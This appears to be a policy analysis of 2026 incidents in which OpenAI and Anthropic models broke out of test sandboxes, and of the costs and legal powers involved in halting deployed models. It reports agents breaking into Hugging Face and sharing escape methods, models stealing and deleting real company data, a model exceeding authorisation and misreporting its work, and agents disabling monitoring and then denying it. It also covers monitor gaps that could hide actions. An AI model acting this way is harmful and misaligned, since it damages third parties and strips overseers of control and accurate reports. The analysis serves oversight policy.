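OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, suspended tests and shelved one launch in the summer and autumn of 2026 after their models got into computers they had no permission to use. In the cases below, neither company withdrew a model that customers were already using. Claude Fable 5, the flagship model that customers did lose that summer, went off sale because of a government order.

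| Case | Model involved | What the developer halted | For how long | What stayed available | Escape attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | Unreleased | Staff access | Limited use resumed before the disclosure | Existing products | Partly |
| Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (July) | A research model, unreleased; GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale | The research model; some research with tools; some training | Training: two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | GPT-5.6 Sol and other products | Yes |
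| Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI (7 August) | Astra, then unreleased | Internal work that fell short of new security rules | Weeks, varying by project | Earlier models; Astra itself from early September | No |
| Internet access during training, OpenAI (20 September) | A research model, unreleased | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Existing products, plus two new ones | Yes, on a small scale |
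| Failed safety tests, OpenAI (28 September) | GPT-6.1 Astra, unreleased | Its October launch | GPT-6.2 followed in November | GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Four break-ins, Anthropic (first three disclosed 30 July) | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, both released; an early Opus 4.6; a research model | Hacking tests; higher-risk training | Up to several weeks; some training was still paused on 31 August | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and other products | Disputed |
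| British government tests (reported 4 August) | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released | Anthropic's outside hacking tests, as above | Resumed by 31 August | Both models | Probably not |
| Anthropic's delayed training run (prospectus) | A new model, not yet trained | The start of training | More than a month | All products | No |

### A flagship product took part in the break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship product at the time, also repeated one of the attacks and copied some private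 test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, and its August report gave no date for using the model again. This is close to what Redwood Research's catch-then-shut-down plan would require, except that the model had no customers. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol and said the incident had not affected its products' functionality or availability. Redwood's stricter recommendation is to halt every model about as capable as the one caught. That would probably have covered GPT-5.6 Sol too, because OpenAI describes the research model as comparable to it in scale, though scale isn't quite the same as capability.

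OpenAI explained the difference by saying that customers use GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that the tests lacked. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to the original tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

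OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, adding decoy targets that the model could attack if it gave up on solving the task honestly. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model went after the decoys in 56% of tests. Few customers ask a model to write attacks on software, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. It does mean that OpenAI was relying on the safeguards, rather than the model's own restraint, to control a deployed model.

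After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its researchers from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited version of this work fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the training stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after the company linked its agents to the break-in. None of this interrupted service to customers. The technology site tbreak told its readers in the United Arab Emirates that the pause covered training, not the running of finished models.

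OpenAI had missed two earlier opportunities to halt. In late May, some of its staff noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI blocked one of the routes they had used, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet the day the rebuild finished and began breaking into Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

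This is the clearest evidence from 2026 against repairing a fault without halting the work. OpenAI had fixed what it could see, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know that the agents had been leaving each other messages and sharing ways to escape. A developer can fail to stop in time because one team hasn't told another what it saw. Lost sales can't explain the decision to restart, because no customer was paying for the tests.

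OpenAI had more success with another unreleased model, which it had trained to work on long tasks and then let some staff use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access when the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI added monitoring and new tests before letting staff use the model again. IT Brief UK reports that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. A developer can evidently suspend a model, look for the fault and bring it back under tighter control, but OpenAI did this with a small group of its own employees, who had no contracts to cancel and could go back to other tools.

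### Astra went on sale within a month

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, and means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

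A significant amount of that work was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Within days, it began selling the model as GPT-6 Astra.

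OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so this halt probably reduced its sales. The setback to research may have been larger, and OpenAI complained about it more. It mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it had paused training. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), although the break-in had made them more urgent. In its own posts, it cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities. The reason matters for predicting what OpenAI would do next time. If the pause was mainly a reaction to a model's misbehaviour, it is a modest precedent for withdrawing a model that tries to escape, but if it was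 mainly meant to prepare OpenAI's security for a more capable product, it is closer to an ordinary launch delay.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts was a false alarm. This alert may not have been in that category, but if it was, OpenAI stopped the run about two hours late, even though no customer would have noticed the interruption.

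OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause on tool use seems to have applied only inside the company. The announcement's wording could also have covered customers, many of whom use OpenAI's models to run code or search the web. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company later described the work it had resumed as RL training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models.

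The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the 11-day figure fits only Mint's date of 20 September. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the company fixed. It also barred internet access during frontier model training.

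OpenAI launched two new products, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while training was suspended. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* puts the launch in the week before 28 September. OpenAI had already finished training both, and neither was the model that had reached the chatbot, so selling them did not contradict the pause. But customers or investors who watched only its products would have thought the company was speeding up.

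Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the pause was still in force. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer couldn't conceal the withdrawal of a deployed model this way. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called it "the case for safety by press release". That was somewhat harsh, since OpenAI soon published a long technical report and let outside evaluators examine its systems, but she was right that nobody outside the company could have enforced the pause.

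### GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised, without checking first, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

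Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Customers want that persistence, but it also makes a model more likely to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI had seen the same problem in July, when most of the trouble came from agents that would not give up on apparently impossible tasks.

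Shelving the model is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up future revenue for safety. The model would have been one of the company's main products for the autumn, and OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference. GPT-6.2 apparently followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers new Astra and Sol models. If the new Astra replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. They disliked what they got, and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months. Forlini doesn't mention caution among the complaints, though a more cautious model might well be more annoying to use.

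GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, Mint reports. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the reverse. Astra never went after the decoys, as GPT-5.6 Sol had, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. The case for withdrawal was not clear-cut, because the institute's attacks were simulated and two sets of tests can disagree for many reasons. Still, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra despite a government institute's doubts, although it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own doubts alone.

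Jain said OpenAI has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" when it ships a model to users. A company could apply that bar just as strictly after launch, but in practice an unreleased model has to pass before it goes on sale, while a released one stays on sale until somebody makes a convincing case against it. An older model can therefore remain on sale when equally strong evidence would stop a new one from being released.

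### Anthropic found out after the models had shipped

Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins months after they happened. It identified the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases in July, and the earliest of the three incidents it first reported dated from April. In August it found a fourth, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work to check that it had missed nothing worse.

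All four incidents happened in the kind of hacking test that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. If someone had read the records promptly, the company might have been able to delay a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. By the time anyone looked, customers and partners already had Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic would have had to withdraw the models to stop them.

Anthropic had restarted its hacking tests by 31 August, with stronger isolation and a new filter that blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment. Outside organisations could also resume testing under new rules, including closer monitoring and clear instructions about what a model may attack. Anthropic had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) exercises for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some exercises were still awaiting human review.

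Claude Fable 5 stayed on sale, protected by its filters. Partners use Mythos 5 without those filters, but Anthropic announced no interruption to their access. At the end of August, it said it was still developing rules for them.

A simple commercial motive does not easily explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 in use. The model has few users, and they probably bring in little money compared with Fable 5, so suspending it would have cost little. Anthropic may have thought the partners using it were doing useful work that no other model could do as well. But Anthropic's reassurance about ordinary use is weaker here, because these partners work in cybersecurity and are more likely than most customers to tell the model to attack something. The safety case for keeping a released model in use seems to have been weakest in the weeks before the new rules were ready.

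Anthropic had already slowed its work before any of the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

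Of Anthropic's voluntary halts, the pause on new features was the most likely to reduce its revenue, since customers might have paid for them. But existing products were selling so quickly that Anthropic could neglect new ones for a while. A developer with stalled sales would find the same decision harder.

The Indian Express reports that the delay to a new model's training, disclosed in the prospectus, was separate from the pauses that followed the break-ins. The company delayed the training to guard against theft, and no model had misbehaved. The protections might also help contain an escape attempt, since a thief and a model trying to copy itself would both have to get the weights out of the company's computers.

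### How far these were escape attempts

The Hugging Face break-in meets the definition used here because the agents acted to gain access outside the limits OpenAI had set. They were trying to cheat on a test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many had already found the right answer but kept attacking because they wrongly thought the test would also check how they had found it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

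Some of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and others refused to take part. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model trying to copy its weights to an outside machine, which would have been the clearest kind of escape.

The September incident was similar but much smaller, since the model got limited internet access and OpenAI contained it. An AI-generated summary above the Straits Times article called the incident an "escape attempt", but the article itself said only that the model had used a configuration error to go online.

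Anthropic's cases are more open to dispute. Its models used a connection left open by mistake, and Anthropic had not told them which systems they could attack. Even so, they entered systems that Anthropic had never intended them to touch, and the details vary in how bad they look:

- The early Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. A working way to give up might have prevented the attack.
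- Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. It downloaded user data and deleted records anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic re-ran the scenario with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most of the later re-runs it carried on.

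Mythos 5 remains the hardest to excuse, given how it behaved in its own re-runs.

The British tests involved less of an escape. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access and said Mythos 5 did not leave its sandbox (the sealed environment in which a test runs), according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The institute found no resulting harm. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions in those tests, which with Mythos 5's 17 would account for all 19. Nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which the institute thought might have contributed to the problem.

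OpenAI's long-running model is somewhere in between. It tried to connect to other machines on the company's network, including some that belonged to employees it had no reason to contact. GPT-6.1 Astra was very good at hacking. During tests it overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, which is worrying in a product but isn't an escape attempt.

In the strongest of these cases, a deployed model played only a secondary role, and it was running without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic have not described a model that tried to escape while working for a customer with every safeguard switched on. Their behaviour in 2026 shows what they do after a serious incident in the laboratory, so any prediction about how they would respond to such an escape attempt has to be more tentative.

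### Limits that reached customers

OpenAI restricted one product that customers could buy, GPT-6 Astra. The model came with a monitor that checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task midway. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

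These limits are an exception to the pattern. They applied to paying customers and would have annoyed those who wanted to leave an agent working alone for hours. But they arrived with a new model, so nobody lost a feature they were already paying for, and OpenAI could sell Astra as an improvement even with the limits. Imposing the same monitor on an older product would have better tested the company's willingness to upset its existing customers.

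A monitor of this kind can also replace a withdrawal. If a copy of the model misbehaves, the developer stops one task, and the other customers never hear about it. This is far cheaper than taking the model off sale, and for minor faults it is probably the right response. The danger is that a developer will rely on the monitor for faults it can't catch.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their products on sale because they trusted their safeguards, but both had recent evidence that safeguards of this kind can fail. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. At Anthropic, one type of monitor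 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

The halts of 2026 mostly affected training, testing and unreleased models. They lasted from days to several weeks, and developers kept selling their existing products. However, OpenAI gave no end date for the quarantine of the research model, which never had any customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic explain this pattern by saying that the break-ins happened in tests with reduced safeguards, so they stopped the tests. They also traced part of the misbehaviour to training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the July research model, and that further training reinforced them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises from its own collection, and in simulations the model became willing to break out of its environment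 and attack other systems. Pausing training until the exercises are fixed is a sensible response to these findings.

But if training taught the models bad habits, pausing training doesn't fix the models that have already learned them. OpenAI's decoy tests found such a habit in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The companies therefore can't use the training explanation to justify leaving their products alone, and have to point to their safeguards instead. That argument may be sound, but it is also the one that costs them the least revenue.

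The commercial explanation also has gaps. Developers protecting only their profits would probably not have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or moved 150 engineers off new products. OpenAI's failure to stop its tests in early July had nothing to do with sales, and Anthropic's decision to leave Mythos 5 with its partners probably did not either. Neither company defended continued sales by saying that less careful rivals would take its customers.

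Buck Shlegeris's prediction was reasonably accurate. OpenAI's pauses in August and September roughly matched the brief stop and fix he had described, though OpenAI was stricter than he predicted with the research model it had caught, which it stopped using. Neither company believed it had caught a model secretly working against it, so his prediction for that case remains untested.

Sam Altman evidently thinks investors could influence such decisions. At the end of September, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because he wanted it to make its current decisions without the outside pressure a listed company faces. OpenAI was then in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to the Chinese news report *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (凤凰网, 2026). Private investors were apparently willing to discuss that price in the same week that OpenAI shelved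 a flagship model, while its most advanced training was still on hold. They had not yet had to consider what OpenAI would be worth if it withdrew a model customers were already paying for.

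## How large a halt these pressures allow

Anthropic has enough cash to keep all its recent models off sale for more than a year. But no developer appears to have voluntarily kept a frontier model from existing customers for even a month because of its behavior. Pressure from competitors and customers, along with doubts about the evidence, would probably end a halt long before the money ran out.

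### Seven halts, from smallest to largest

The table below ranks seven halts by how much they take away from customers. The costs are Anthropic's, at October's sales rate of about $1.56 billion a week. Unless otherwise noted, the halt covers every model less than six months old (80% of revenue), and half of the spending on those models moves to a fallback. Going by this summer's spending, halting only Fable 5 would cost about a seventh as much, and halting only Opus 4.8 about a third.

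| Halt | Assumption | Approximate cost | Pressure that bites first | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict tools or risky features | Customers spend a tenth less on the models | $0.1 billion a week | Complaints from programmers | Google and Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 |
| Limit access to selected customers | Everyone else gets the fallback | $0.2–0.5 billion a week | Anger among excluded customers | None for a model already on general sale |
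| Roll back for days | Five days | $0.4 billion | Broken software | OpenAI and a GPT-4o update, 2025 |
| Roll back for weeks | Three weeks | $1.9 billion | Customers trying rivals | None by choice; Fable 5 by government order |
| Withdraw for a quarter | 13 weeks | $8.1 billion | Investors' doubts about growth | None |
| Withdraw until the cause is understood | Six months, with 35% of spending kept on average | $21 billion | Doubts about paying for computing contracts | None |
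| Withdraw every model trained the same way and stop training | All sales stop | $20 billion a quarter | Customers and staff leaving for good | None |

These figures leave out customers who never return. Every 5% of revenue that Anthropic lost for good would cost it another $4 billion a year. A small halt can also become expensive if it lasts. After 15 weeks, the restriction on tools would have cost as much as the three-week rollback.

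Developers have chosen to make small halts. In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and within days it returned ChatGPT to the previous version. That is the nearest thing to a voluntary rollback over a model's own behaviour. It was about as easy as a rollback can be, because the update was only days old and customers had not come to rely on it.

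Developers have so far restricted access to models at launch. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public when it announced the model in September, so nobody lost access they already had (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The cost of taking access away depends on how many customers the developer keeps. If Anthropic kept only customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, it would lose about $0.2 billion a week, but remove only about a quarter of the spending and presumably a similar share of the use. If it kept only its five largest customers, it would lose about $0.5 billion a week.

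There is no precedent for halting a deployed frontier model for three months or more. OpenAI's indefinite quarantine of the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in affected no customers. The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX lasted 20 months, but regulators imposed it after two crashes. A developer that also stopped training would have no new model to sell when the halt ended, and many of its researchers would probably have left. Anthropic could pay its bills through such a halt for roughly two years, but it might not have much of a business left at the end.

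### What keeps a model off sale, and what brings it back

Suppose a developer has withdrawn a model and reconsiders every week. Let *c* be the cost of another week off sale, *p* the chance that the model still has the fault, *q* the chance that a faulty model on sale would cause a serious incident that week, and *L* the cost of such an incident to the developer. A developer that counts only its own money keeps the model off sale as long as:

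*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If *q* is 10% and *L* is $10 billion, the developer would bring the model back in the middle case, where half the spending moves to the fallback and another week costs $0.62 billion, once it thought there was less than a 62% chance that the fault remained. If the fallback kept 80% of the spending, another week would cost only $0.25 billion, and the developer would wait until the chance fell below 25%. If the fallback kept 20%, another week would cost about $1 billion, and the developer would end the halt if it had almost any doubt that the fault remained. The values of *q* and *L* are invented, but with other values it would still be true that a developer with a good fallback can demand better evidence before it resumes sales.

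A clear lead helps in the same way, because customers who look elsewhere find nothing better. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer only a few weeks ahead could hardly have waited four months. But Mythos was not on general sale, so the wait cost Anthropic no existing revenue.

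A rival's launch can shorten a halt by making each further week more expensive. Half of the leaders in Epoch AI's count lost their place within about seven weeks. If the chance of a change of leader is the same every week, a new leader has about a 26% chance of appearing during a three-week halt and a 72% chance during a 13-week one. If rivals halted comparable models too, the developer would lose few customers to them and could wait much longer.

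The strength of the evidence sets the starting value of *p*. If executives had a log of the model sending its weights to an outside machine, they might start near 100%. After an incident that could be a badly configured test, they might start at 50%, and in the middle case they would never withdraw the model. A plausible quick fix can lower *p* very fast, perhaps faster than it should. Buck Shlegeris suggested that a reasonable observer might put the chance that a hastily retrained model was still scheming at about 60%. In this example, 60% is just low enough for the developer to put the model back on sale.

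Real harm raises *L*, since victims can sue and governments are more likely to act. If an incident would cost $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the developer would wait until *p* fell below about 31%. Harm that occurs outside a test, as in the second 737 MAX crash, also makes the danger harder to doubt.

A government order or an advance commitment can make the decision depend less on this calculation. Anthropic disagreed with the order against Fable 5 from the beginning but still kept the model off sale for 19 days, because officials decided when the halt could end. A commitment is weaker because the company can usually change it, but breaking a public promise is embarrassing and may lead staff to leave.

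A commitment also has to specify what would trigger it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would notice this and then stop. A promise to withdraw a model after an escape attempt would have the same gap unless it specified who decides, what evidence they need, and what would allow the model to return.

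A pending share sale could shorten a halt because each extra week might delay or shrink the funding. OpenAI, which has yet to list, is more exposed to this pressure than Anthropic, which has already raised its money. But TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* puts Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion after the first days of trading, below the roughly $1.5 trillion at which it sold shares. Its new shareholders have already lost money, and its executives may be reluctant to give them more bad news.

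Investors have at least tolerated a delay to training. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its latest training delay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it can't say how much of the rise was due to the delay. The delayed model was also not yet on sale, so the rise is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to lost sales.

Customers with no alternative would also push for an early return. They are unlikely to leave for good, so the halt costs the developer less, but they suffer the most and have the best case for an exception. The government granted one to some users of Mythos 5 four days before it lifted its order. A hospital or power company that depended on a withdrawn model would probably ask for the same treatment.

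### Repairing the fault and proving the model safe

Anthropic needed about two weeks to train the filter that let Fable 5 return. OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days, during which it patched the flaws that had let its test agents leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Such work can finish quickly because engineers can list the flaws, fix them and retest. Patching a sandbox makes escape harder, but the model may still try just as often.

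On 3 October, two days after OpenAI resumed training, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. A staff member had told the agent not to send messages about its task, and the agent applied that instruction to the alerts. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring system while moving a program and then falsely told the user that it had not. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that both models were already available to the public.

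A model that meant to escape would have good reason to begin by weakening its monitor, although doing so isn't an escape attempt in itself, and the GPT-6.1 Sol agent may simply have taken an instruction too literally. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Three weeks after the end of the security repairs, which had taken 11 days, the company didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for why its agents had interfered with their own monitoring. It promised more reviews and stricter rules but apparently withdrew neither model.

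It is hard to show that a model no longer intends to escape, partly for statistical reasons. If a model passes *n* independent tests without misbehaving, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 3/*n* of the time. Three million clean tests would therefore put the rate below about one in a million, but a model that handled 100 million sessions a day could still misbehave up to 100 times a day.

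That calculation also assumes that the model acts the same in tests as it does at work. A model that intended to escape, and could recognise a test, might pass all three million. Some of Anthropic's newer models have already correctly stated that they were in a simulation before misbehaving in it. Testers would need to read the model's aims directly, and they have no reliable way to do so. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

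Even an ordinary repair can take far longer than a company expects. When Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it took about six months to return to some paying customers. Google knew what was wrong with the pictures and could check each new one by looking at it. A developer investigating an escape attempt would have to find out what was wrong with the model, and couldn't confirm a fix just by looking at its outputs.

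The investigation could easily outlast the model's commercial life. Customers spend most of their money on recent models, so a model withdrawn for a year would be worth little when it returned. Withdrawing a model until the cause is understood would therefore often mean retiring it. The cost to the developer would then depend mainly on whether it could sell a successor trained in much the same way.

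A developer can restore service in stages while it investigates. It could withdraw the model on the day of the catch, return it to a few closely watched customers after two weeks, and later offer it to everyone without its riskiest tools. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back in roughly this way, with selected organisations first and a stricter filter for the public. A developer that did this would recover most of its revenue early, but it would rely on its restrictions for as long as the model's intentions stayed unknown, which might be the whole time the model was on sale.

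### Published estimates of how long to stop

The best-known figure, Amodei's "extra year or two", concerns development. In his September essay, he wanted that time before models reached critical levels of capability, so that researchers could improve alignment. He did not ask anyone to take existing models off sale. His November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

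The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also concerns development. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, in a particular country or worldwide. A company could follow that policy and keep selling every current model, including one that had tried to escape.

Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied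 with its progress by January.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and that the company alone decides what counts as satisfactory. These are fair criticisms of a training delay, but they would apply less to a withdrawal because customers would know immediately that the model was gone. Anthropic would still decide when it was ready to return.

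Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for models that are a large step forward, and to let a regulator extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic could still use the model for safety and security research during the wait, and the rule alone wouldn't stop it from selling the model.

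| Estimate or proposal | Length | Deployment or development? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Six months | Development: large training runs |
| Amodei, September | One or two extra years | Development: before critical capabilities |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks | Development: start of training |
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days | Development: use in capabilities research |
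| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days, extendable | Development: use in capabilities research |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | About four months | Deployment, but before general release |
| Shlegeris's minimum response to a catch | Until independent experts agree | Deployment and internal use |

None of these sources gives a number of days for which a model that customers already use could be withdrawn. Shlegeris discusses the closest case, but he deliberately sets a condition rather than a date. He predicts that a long pause is extremely implausible but doesn't say how long a short one would last.

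IANS reports that Anthropic has also held back some other advanced models from general release because they did not yet meet its standards, and that it limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. Amodei admitted that such decisions had led to "costly delays", TVN24 reports. The company did not publish the cost, so it can't be used to check the estimates in the ranking above.

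### Who can order a withdrawal

The European Commission can order a halt in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves as one of the risks, so an escape attempt would fit. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it would probably take weeks or months to act. It appears not to have used the withdrawal power yet.

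The Commission could fine a developer that ignored it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine this year would be roughly $140 million. In the middle case, Anthropic would lose that much in less than two days if it withdrew its models worldwide, or in about eight days if it withdrew them only in the EU and made a fifth of its sales there. Next year's maximum will be above $1 billion because Anthropic's revenue has grown so much. A withdrawal from the EU would leave the model on sale everywhere else.

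American export controls work faster, as the Fable 5 order showed, but they are awkward for this purpose because they target foreign users, and a model trying to escape is no safer with American ones. Americans lost the model only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the foreign nationals named in the order. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling to most of its American customers.

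The US government's other legal powers are doubtful. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no federal statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. The government would therefore have to stretch older laws, such as the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The commenter adds that the Supreme Court recently refused to let the president use the emergency powers act to impose peacetime tariffs. The comment is about slowing development and isn't a legal opinion, but a developer could raise much the same objections to an order to withdraw a product.

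Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit access to a model, disable a capability, move users to an earlier version, or shut the model down, in proportion to the danger. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors. Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to carry out such orders.

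The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It therefore probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted much of the interest in the bill. It might have covered the two October incidents at OpenAI, which happened during ordinary work and involved models that were on sale.

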